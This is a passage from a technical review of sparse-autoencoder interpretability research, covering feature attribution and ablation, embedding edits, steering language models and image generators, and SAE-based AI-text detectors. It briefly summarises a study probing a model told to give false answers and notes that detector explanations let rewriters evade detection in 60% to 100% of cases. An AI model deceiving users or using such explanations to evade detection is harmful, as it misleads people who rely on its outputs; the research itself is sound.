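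Attribution also helped to choose features for ablation on new prompts. Sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. The attribution rule also had a built-in advantage, because it picked the set with the largest predicted effect and larger effects counted as better in the test.

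### A gradient without the activation is not enough

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about factual statements. They ranked an SAE's features by how well their decoder directions aligned with a probe for truth, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two lists shared only about 12% of their top features. Neither ranking accounted for how active a feature was, and these results don't show that gradient rankings beat probe rankings in general.

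They then ablated 16 features at a time and counted how many answers flipped between "True" and "False".

| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Most active in the probe's output (alignment combined with activation) | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Top of the probe list | 6.1% |
| Top of the gradient list | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient list did no better than the probe list, perhaps because some of its features were barely active, like the sabotage feature in the earlier example of dangerous advice. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test full attribution scores. The set that combined the probe with activation did best, so probe information can be useful when researchers also account for how active each feature is.

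### Scores that explain a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got a much less favorable result for attribution. They used GPT-2 Small, an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7, and film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. They trained two probes to predict the label from the features at a sentence's last token. The linear probe was right for 76% of sentences, and a small neural network that used only 116 features was right for about 74%.

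They then explained each probe's output with SHAP (a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values), integrated gradients, and gradient times input, using average activations as the baseline. To test the scores, they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in how strongly it predicted "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

The table gives the rank correlations between the scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, and the effects of steering 116 features at the last token.

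| Probe and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, raw probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Scores from all the attribution methods correlated weakly with the size of the effects, and none predicted their direction. The correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In smaller tests with 20 randomly chosen features, repeated ten times, none remained significant after correction.

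The raw weights predicted direction much better than the scores computed from them. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.47, the score is 0.06, but a baseline average of 0.53 would give −0.06. The sign of the average score is therefore a poor guide even to the sign of the probe's own weight. At least in the linear case, the failure probably comes more from averaging than from attribution to individual sentences.

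Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the averaged scores did, but still weakly. Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence scores' rank correlation with the signed effects of ablation was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores predicted the size of the effects about as well as the sentence scores for the linear probe and clearly better for the network.

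### Inserted and deleted sentiment

A poor match could also mean that the test is too noisy to detect faithful scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore constructed 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits with known effects. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, and the other added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the scores ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

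SHAP scores reached 0.792 for inserted sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the weaker result for deletions isn't due to a less sensitive measurement. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes across many features. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence more reliably than its absence.

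The edits also differ in position and length, though. The added clause is several words long and comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features. The deletion removes one word, which can be anywhere in the sentence. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same word at the same place.

The averaged SHAP scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792 on insertions. Because this fixed list of features did as well as an explanation of the particular sentence, the result is weaker evidence that attribution can trace a specific change.

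### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

For the network probe, the feature rankings from the three attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. This agreement is weak evidence for the scores, because Xie and Al-Moubayed applied all three methods to the same probe, with the same inputs and similar baselines. If the probe relies on something that GPT-2 doesn't use, all three methods will be wrong about GPT-2 in the same way.

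The clearest example is the linear probe, where the three methods reduce to the same formula and agree perfectly, yet their scores' correlation with the direction of the effects is −0.05. Comparing methods can expose a programming error or show that a result doesn't depend on the choice of method, but it can't replace an intervention. Averaging several methods, as Mamalakis and colleagues did for their diagnostic model, likewise cancels only the errors that the methods don't share.

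Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily make gradient estimates more accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that most of the error in these estimates comes from a few components of the model, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task, so averaging would not remove it. The paper measures a few well-chosen components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the others.

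### Why the two results are compatible

Guo and colleagues compute the gradient of the model's output and then measure how an intervention changes that same output. Xie and Al-Moubayed explain a separate probe, then measure how an intervention changes GPT-2's choice of words. Their scores can fail to predict that change because they explain the probe badly or because the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

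Suppose exclamation marks are more common in positive reviews. A probe may give an exclamation-mark feature a large weight, and its SHAP score would correctly reflect that the feature raises the probe's output. If ablating the feature hardly changes GPT-2's preference for "wonderful", the score is faithful to the probe but not to GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because researchers often use probes to draw conclusions about the model itself.

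Their result is therefore closer to the weak probe predictions in Guo and colleagues' experiments than to the accurate gradient predictions. GPT-2's small size doesn't explain the difference, since the gradient had the right sign 92% of the time in that model. The near-perfect correlations that Zhang and Wang found for SAE features also came from GPT-2 Small, at layers 5 and 9, and they too used the gradient of the model's own output.

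### What a fair test would hold fixed

Both studies have important limits. Guo and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on short prompts with known answers, and used one layer of each model. Gradients could be less accurate for long answers, where an intervention can change all the text that follows. Xie and Al-Moubayed used one small model, one layer and one task. They also chose the steering strength by its effect on a different probe, at layer 11, rather than on the words whose scores they measured.

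The studies also treat the reconstruction error differently. Guo and colleagues keep it by adding each edit to the original activation vector. Xie and Al-Moubayed replace the vector with its reconstruction and compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. This comparison removes the direct effect of the replacement, but later layers still receive an altered vector and may respond differently to the edit. Part of the mismatch could therefore come from the SAE rather than the attribution method.

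A fair test would vary only the scoring method and keep the model, SAE, layer, prompts, features, token positions, intervention, output and treatment of the reconstruction error the same. The simplest such experiment would rescore the 116 features in the film-review study using the gradient of GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". If the new scores predicted the measured effects much better than the SHAP scores did, the probe would be the main source of the failure. If they didn't, the problem would lie in the intervention, measurement noise or the linear estimate itself.

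The test should also include interventions of the size people use in practice. Large changes can alter which features a later SAE selects, and first-order estimates miss this, as *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows for TopK.

The size of each edit also affects the comparison, because strongly active features give larger edits. In *From Activation to Intervention*, steering the patch features with the highest attribution changed a class-token feature by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features, a ratio of about 33. But the edits to the top features were also about four times as large, and the ratio falls to about 10 when the changes are measured relative to edit size. The raw figures therefore overstate how much better the attribution scores were at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive.

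## Splitting text into concepts that can be edited

An SAE can split two representations of a text into concepts. One is the embedding of a whole passage, a single vector that search systems use to compare texts by meaning. The other is the activations inside a language model as it writes, with one vector per token. After a passage embedding is edited, a decoder has to turn it back into text. Editing activations while the model writes affects every step, and the effects build up because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Image generators also start from text vectors, and some image-editing methods change those.

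### One passage, one concept

In early 2024, a researcher at the software company Notion built a system that edits passages through their embeddings. It used a text autoencoder, a model with an encoder that compresses a passage into one vector, its embedding, and a decoder that turns an embedding back into text. The researcher computed embeddings for about 31 million English sentences and trained SAEs on them. The SAE for embeddings of 1,024 numbers had about 8,000 features.

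GPT-4 labeled each feature from the sentences that activated it most strongly, but it tended to give vague labels that would fit almost any sentence. To filter these out, GPT-4 also estimated the share of activating sentences and the share of inactive sentences that fit each label. The label's confidence score was the first share minus the second, so a label that fits 90% of the activating sentences and 85% of the inactive ones scores only 0.05. Features with high scores included legal terminology, mentions of the number two, sentences in French and the "not…, but…" construction.

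One test passage had two sentences. The first describes research on the future of knowledge and creative work, aided by machines that understand language. In the second, the writer builds software interfaces to help people become clearer thinkers and "more prolific dreamers". The edit raises a feature labeled "Nautical terms and situations". The encoder turns the passage into a vector $x$, and the SAE gives the feature's coefficient $f_i$. The system then replaces this coefficient with a chosen value $v$ and keeps everything else, including the reconstruction error:

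$$x' = x + (v-f_i)\,d_i$$

Finally, the decoder writes a new passage from $x'$. The new passage is about knowledge and "navigating under sail", and in its second sentence "she designed software" to help crews navigate better. The nautical theme is clear, but the writer has changed from "I" to "she", and the passage no longer mentions machines that understand language.

A simpler method adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction without checking the current coefficient. In this example, it lost more of the original, including the software. The formula shows that both methods move the vector along the same line, so they can differ only in how far they move it. A smaller step is therefore a more likely reason for the other method's cleaner result than the researcher's explanation, which was that the SAE had learned to undo some of the interference between features.

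Interference arises because decoder directions overlap. Suppose two active features have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same directions. Adding $(1,0)$ raises the first feature's score by 1 but also raises the second's by 0.6. Adding $(1,-0.75)$ raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The researcher's third method starts from the simple edit and uses gradient descent to search for such corrections, bringing the edited vector's coefficients as close as possible to the desired ones.

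This method kept more of the passage's original wording, which now ended with "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers", but "I" still became "she" and the mention of software disappeared. After hundreds of informal trials, the researcher concluded that simple addition worked best for broad topics and styles, where related concepts should change together. The gradient method was better for adding a particular word or number.

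Some edits did more damage. Raising the French feature produced broken French about game theory and communication. Raising the features for history, baking and sailing together gave a sentence that mixed shipwrecks with cake decorations, so the edits did combine, but the result was not useful. The examples are hand-picked, and the researcher judged the system less capable than prompting a larger model.

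### What would count as success

A successful edit adds the concept, preserves the rest of the passage and leaves the text fluent. After the nautical edit, the same "I" would still build software to help people think, but for sailors or with images of the sea. The strength should also be adjustable, so that raising the coefficient slightly adds a hint of the sea and raising it a lot makes the sea the main subject.

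The right baseline for judging an edit is the decoder's output from the unedited vector, because the decoder can introduce changes of its own. Editing with an unrelated feature, a feature for randomness, also turned "I" into "she", so that change probably came from the decoder or from any disturbance to the vector, rather than from the nautical feature.

Studies often measure only part of this. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), a language model compares steered and unsteered text and rates the change in the target concept from 1 to 5, where 3 means no difference and 4 or more counts as success. The rating measures whether the concept changed, but not whether the edit damaged anything else.

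### Editing a search query

Embedding edits are easier to use when nobody has to turn the edited vector back into text. A search system, for example, ranks papers by how close their embeddings are to the query's, so it can use an edited query vector directly. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied such edits to searches for scientific papers. They trained TopK SAEs on OpenAI embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts.

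O'Neill and colleagues also found groups of features, which they call families, by counting which features were active on the same abstracts. In each family, a broad parent feature is active alongside several narrower ones that are seldom active together. In principle, a user could adjust a whole subject at once through its family, instead of one narrow topic.

The researchers tested the edits on 50 real queries from each field. In each query, they set one active feature to zero and raised an inactive one. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and tried to pick the changed features from five options. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change. When the edited query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, feature edits were about 20% more accurate than rewriting. For whole families of features, only reducing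 a concept worked better than rewriting.

The comparison favors feature edits in two ways. O'Neill and colleagues used only features with very reliable labels, and they measured faithfulness to the original query by embedding similarity, which a feature edit controls directly. A rewritten query can preserve what the user wants and still have a less similar embedding because its wording differs. The test also does not show whether a researcher would find the new papers more useful.

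### Comparing collections of text

A passage vector can also come from the activation vectors of a language model that reads the passage. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE of about 65,000 features and recorded each feature's highest coefficient across the document's tokens. The resulting vector shows which concepts occur in a document, but not where or how often. The vector is used for analysis because no decoder turns it back into text.

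SAE features can be used to find how two collections of documents differ, by comparing the share of documents in which each feature is active. Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often, by 20 percentage points. A language model checked each proposed difference against the answers. On average, the SAE method proposed larger differences than two methods that used only language models, and it used between about an eighth and a half as many tokens. It saved the most when comparing many models, because it needs to process each answer only once.

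Users can also choose which properties the vectors represent. When Jiang and colleagues kept only features related to step-by-step reasoning, the vectors grouped solutions to math problems by style of explanation, while ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. The SAE's groups were not always more distinct. A language model given only the groups' descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the correct group, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

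The SAE vectors matched or beat the baselines on most datasets in searches for a property of the text rather than its subject. An ordinary embedding search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a document about loops, whereas a search with the SAE vectors returned a text that repeated itself. The SAE vectors worked best on chat transcripts and similar material, which resembled the SAE's training data.

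The most convincing case comes from the data used to train the model Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many of the math answers ended with "I hope it is correct". The features only suggested that Tulu 3 might have learned the phrase, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed it by testing the model on new prompts. Tulu 3 also used the phrase in some coding answers when the question had several parts and featured a character. They note that SAEs can miss concepts that are present and that the method takes more compute than ordinary embeddings for clustering and search.

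### Detecting AI-written text

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built AI-text detectors whose decisions depend only on features with tested labels. They took features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and kept each feature's highest coefficient in the document. They then discarded features whose labels poorly predicted how strongly documents activated them. The verdict is a simple weighted sum of the remaining features, so an editor can easily see how much each one contributed.

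The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. A perfect score is 100. The first column covers texts similar to the training data, and the other two cover new collections.

| Detector | Similar texts | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
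| Labeled features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Labeled features of the original Gemma | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Grammar and style statistics | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

Replacing the fine-tuned model with its own labeled features reduced accuracy only slightly, but the features, like the model, did poorly on the COLING test set. The original Gemma's features, from an SAE adapted to this kind of text, did much better on unfamiliar material. With false positives limited to 5% of human texts, they detected 89% of the AI-written texts in the COLING set, compared with 53% for the fine-tuned model.

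Every trained detector was almost perfect on academic peer reviews, and the features help explain why. One feature was active on double colons after bold section headings, which occurred in about 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responded to the word "thorough". Evidence for a human author included sentences beginning with "I" and hedges such as "seems". An auditor might reasonably reject the double colons as a formatting accident, and can remove that feature from this kind of detector.

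Dugan and colleagues also tested the labels by editing the texts. They asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one labeled feature at a time, then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied collection. The rewrites also changed features they weren't meant to change. For the fine-tuned model's labeled features on the varied collection, the targeted feature shifted by an average of 0.63, while other features shifted by 0.27.

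People can also use the explanations to avoid detection. Generic requests to make a text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts, but giving the rewriting model the list of active features and repeating the process three times changed 60% to 100%. In an informal check, about half of the labels tested were too broad.

### Steering a model as it writes

Researchers steer a language model with a feature by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations. The text doesn't change if the multiple is too small and becomes incoherent if it is too large. Even with a multiple in between, the text can include the concept but ignore the user's request.

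In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used a "hair" feature to steer Gemma 2 as it continued the opening "She saw a". With weak steering, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and with strong steering it just repeated "hair". A feature for the word "primary" never produced a useful result. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the word before it had been "primary".

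Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on a scale that penalizes all three failures. A language model gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

An answer whose parts score 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall. If any part is zero, the overall score is zero, so unchanged text, fluent text on the wrong subject and incoherent text all score zero. The measure doesn't compare the answer with what the model would have written without steering, so an answer can score 2 even if steering changed far more than the concept.

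For two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the existing labels of SAE features. They tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one using five instructions and tested it on five others. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. The difference between the average activation vectors of texts with and without the concept, used as a direction, scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165.

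Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of this result. They tried to avoid this by choosing, for each concept, the feature that best distinguished texts containing it from other texts. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. So a feature that reliably detects a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it.

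### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Arad and colleagues therefore scored these two roles separately. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, the same kind of list that Liu and Deng used to interpret features.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. If a feature's activation peaks on a listed token in 82 of 100 passages, the score is 0.82. A high score means the feature responds to the same tokens that its direction promotes.

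The output score measures what happens when the feature is amplified. The model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature strongly raised. In each case, Arad and colleagues take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature raised minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the gain in probability. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the "hair" feature had scores of 0 and 0.81.

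Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between usually scored low on both. Even features that scored high on both were often poor for steering. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", a word that often follows "contact" but doesn't express the concept.

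Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

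The best results are about three times those of Wu and colleagues and close much of the gap to LoRA, but they are still only about half as good as prompting. Selection accounts for only part of the improvement. At layer 31, repeating the experiment without selection raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and selection added only another 21%, compared with 86% at layer 20. Arad and colleagues suggest that the scores without selection differ between the studies because of different instructions or an unstable judge.

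Selection also makes the test easier, because removing a feature removes its concept from the average, while the other methods had to handle every concept. A higher average over other concepts doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose only feature has a low output score. The output score is still a way to predict, with little compute, which features are worth trying. When the aim is to change something the model already does, attribution can also be used to choose which features to try, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments showed.

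A concept may also need several features. In *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite stories to either follow or break an instruction, such as keeping the story realistic. They found the features that differed most consistently between the versions, then searched for the best combination of adjustments to them. The search rewarded compliance and quality and penalized needless refusals. On storytelling tasks where users try to get around the rules, the edits more than doubled the unedited model's rate of compliance.

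### Whether interpretable features are better for steering

SAEs with more interpretable features tend to be only modestly better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it, and measured steering with the AxBench score. Kendall's rank correlation between the two was 0.298. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared in those with the most active features.

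Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens change, whichever tokens they are. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by output score and 0.328 with the new method. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the gains calculated from the average scores for the three models are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average.

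After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. But they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final score. An SAE that starts with a low score can improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than others. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection.

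Later evidence suggests that how features are labeled matters more than these results imply. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labeled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. With a separate steering strength for each feature, results for several forums came close to LoRA's in AxBench, though prompting remained better.

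Removing the output score from this procedure made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' claim that a feature's activations are a poor guide to how useful it is for steering, but the two studies used activations differently. The input score is based on individual words, whereas the tags describe the subject of a whole post. A feature that is active throughout posts about baseball is more likely to represent the subject than one that responds only to the word "baseball".

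Part of the improvement also comes from easier concepts. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with the original labels, probably because the model understood simple topics better. The gap between steering and prompting narrowed mainly in the concept score, which rates whether the text includes the concept. This supports the claim that the new labels match what the features do. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of zero to text that clearly contained the concept, so some features may steer better than their scores suggest.

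## Splitting a generated image into concepts, patch by patch

In an image generator, each activation vector corresponds to a patch of the image. An SAE attached to one layer therefore gives a map for each feature, showing how strongly the feature is active at each patch. Steering can also be limited to part of the image, because adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations at a few chosen patches tends to make the concept appear there.

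### One map per feature

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that needs only one to four denoising steps. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 transformer blocks, each with several layers of attention. The researchers turned these blocks off one at a time and chose the four whose absence changed the picture most. Of these, down.2.1 is in the part of the U-Net that shrinks the grid, mid.0 is at the narrowest point, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 are in the part that enlarges the grid.

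All four blocks divide the picture into 16 × 16 patches, so in a picture 512 pixels wide each patch covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. The SAEs rebuild a block's update, which is its output minus its input:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{\text{out}}_{ij}-D^{\text{in}}_{ij}\;\approx\; b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{\rho} S^{\rho}_{ij}\,f_\rho$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the patch's row and column, $f_\rho$ is the decoder direction of feature $\rho$, and $S^\rho_{ij}$ is that feature's coefficient at the patch. Because the decomposition uses the block's update, the features represent what this block adds to the image, not everything that earlier layers passed to it.

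To train the SAEs, Surkov and colleagues generated images from 1.5 million prompts, using one denoising step per image, which gave 384 million vectors per block. Each block has its own TopK SAE with 5,120 features, and the same SAE handles all 256 patches. The best SAEs allow 160 active features per patch.

The 256 coefficients of one feature form its feature map. For a prompt describing a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, separate maps in down.2.1 highlighted the suit, the tents and the strings of lights. These maps, like the activation maps of other vision models, don't show which patches or words made a feature active.

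### Painting with a decoder direction

To paint a feature in, Surkov and colleagues add its decoder direction to the block's update:

$$\Delta D'_{ij}=\Delta D_{ij}+A_{ij}\,f_\rho,\qquad A_{ij}=\alpha M_{ij}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a feature for tiger stripes has coefficients of 0, 0, 3 and 4 along a row of four patches. With a mask of 1, 1, 0, 0 and a strength of 5, the edit adds five times the feature's direction at the first two patches, raising their coefficients to about 5, and leaves the other two unchanged. The edit changes the original update, so the reconstruction error remains.

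The edit is local only at this block. Later attention layers can carry its effects to other patches, so the rest of the picture may change even with a mask.

A related edit makes the change proportional to the feature's own coefficient, with $A_{ij}=\beta S^\rho_{ij}$. At $\beta=-1$ this cancels the feature exactly. Surkov and colleagues set $\beta$ to −6 for separate features of the sloth picture, which removed the lights, the tents and the people in the background, each through its own feature. But a $\beta$ of −6 turns a coefficient of 3 into −15, whereas ablation would set it to 0. The pictures are therefore good evidence that these directions control the objects, but they don't show that the objects would disappear if the features were merely absent.

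The researchers also tested features without a prompt, turning off everything else the block contributed. A single feature of down.2.1 often produced a recognizable object or scene, while features of up.0.1 produced textures. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's demonstration page, uses these images to preview what each feature will produce.

### Composition, detail and style

The four blocks appear to have different roles. The table lists the role Surkov and colleagues propose for each block and some of its features in the sloth picture.

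| Block | Proposed role | Where its features were active |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | Tuxedo, tents, strings of lights |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | Lower right part of faces, edge of the picture |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | Suit buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw |
| up.0.1 | Color, texture and style | Animal hair, shadows, glowing lights |

Turning off whole blocks gave similar results. Removing down.2.1 changed the size, orientation and framing of objects, while removing up.0.1 took away most color and texture. Edits to mid.0 had only subtle effects. The features of up.0.0 were effective at changing small details, but seemed to need a suitable context from the other blocks. For example, a button feature works on a suit, but with an empty prompt, up.0.0 features produced only abstract shapes.

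### Transfer to models with more steps

The SAEs were trained only on one-step images, but they also work on SDXL Turbo with four steps and on the original SDXL model with 20 or more. Surkov and colleagues found that the reconstructions still explained much of the variance in the updates throughout the process. After the first few steps, the active features changed little from one step to the next. Edits applied at every step changed the image most, and edits that started later preserved more of the original. Features of up.0.1 began to take effect later than those of down.2.1.

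The original SDXL model needs one adjustment because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each step it runs the network once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\text{output}=u+w\,(p-u)$$

Here $p$ is the result with the prompt, $u$ is the result without it, and $w$ is the guidance strength. Suppose $w$ is 7 and a feature shifts a result by 1. Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt shifts the output by 7. Adding it to both runs shifts the output by only 1, because the difference between $p$ and $u$ stays the same. Adding it to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the other shifts the output by $-1+7\times2=13$. This fits what Surkov and colleagues saw with a tiger-texture feature. It had no visible effect when added to both runs, even at twice the strength, and adding it to one run while subtracting it from the other worked best.

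FLUX, a diffusion transformer, needed its own SAE, so the researchers trained one with 12,288 features on layer 18 of the model's fast version. The SAE's features also worked in the slower 25-step version. The evidence for FLUX consists of example pictures.

### The pig and the bunny

To measure these effects, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a test that moves features from one picture to another while the second is being generated. In one pair of prompts, the first describes a cute pig with big eyes, and the second changes only the pig to a bunny. Both pictures start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the pig and the bunny, and the test then generates the bunny again with some of the pig's features added and some of the bunny's removed.

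To choose the features, the method compares each feature's share of the total activity inside the two outlines:

$$\gamma_\rho=\frac{s^{\text{pig}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{\text{pig}}_{\rho'}}-\frac{s^{\text{bunny}}_\rho}{\sum_{\rho'}s^{\text{bunny}}_{\rho'}}$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the feature's average coefficient inside the outline. Suppose the averages total 40 for the pig and 50 for the bunny. A snout feature with an average of 6 in the pig and 0 in the bunny scores $6/40-0/50=0.15$. A fur feature with averages of 4 and 15 scores $4/40-15/50=-0.20$. The edit adds the features with the highest scores and subtracts those with the lowest.

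RIEBench uses two measures. LPIPS, a distance meant to match human judgments of visual similarity, measures how much the edited picture differs from the original picture of the bunny. CLIP similarity measures how well the edited picture matches the prompt about the pig. Moving more features, or moving them more strongly, usually increases both. A method is better if it matches the new prompt more closely for the same amount of change.

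Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with two alternatives. The first moves individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The second, plain steering, adds the whole update from inside the pig's outline and subtracts the whole update from inside the bunny's. They tested 296 pairs in nine categories, such as changing an object, pose, color or style. SAE features did better than both alternatives in every category except deleting an object. In the example shown for that category, the object moved to another part of the picture.

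Plain steering was still highly effective, and the SAE edit approached it when many features moved at normal strength. This is expected because all the features add up to nearly the whole update. The SAE's advantage is that it can move only part of the difference.

The test has some limits. The researchers kept only pairs in which the pictures showed the intended difference and the outlines were accurate. LPIPS measures the intended change as well as any damage. The method also needs a finished picture of the pig before it can edit the bunny.

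Most of the selected features came from up.0.1 for edits to color, material, background or style, and from up.0.0 for the other categories. Few came from down.2.1, although painting with its features has strong effects. One likely reason is that the two images in a pair share their noise and most of their prompt, so their composition hardly differs. The counts are also only indirect evidence of what each block does, because they reflect differences in coefficients rather than measured effects.

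### Painting with groups of features

Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes Paint With Ember, a tool that replaces most of the prompt with a canvas. Users paint, drag and erase concepts on the 16 × 16 grid of SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block. The prompt only sets the style and is optional.

The SAE behind it has 10,240 features and keeps an average of ten active per patch. Hundreds can be active across a picture, which is too many to handle one by one, so Goodfire groups them by non-negative matrix factorization. This method approximates the table of coefficients $V$, with one row per patch and one column per feature, by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

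$$V\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a factor, a weighted group of features that tend to occur together in this picture. $W$ gives the strength of each factor at each patch. If a dog factor gives a fur feature a weight of 3 and a snout feature a weight of 2, a strength of 2 at some patch corresponds to coefficients of 6 and 4 for those features. Dragging the dog moves the factor's strengths in $W$ to other patches, while changing the kind of dog changes the factor's weights in $H$.

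Goodfire found that three to eight factors usually split an image into the most intuitive parts, such as "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field". Some concepts need all of a factor's features. The SAE has features for cat eyes, for the fur around a cat's face and for close-ups of cats, but none for a complete cat head. Painting with the "cat head" factor produced a cat head, but painting with only its strongest feature produced a different creature.

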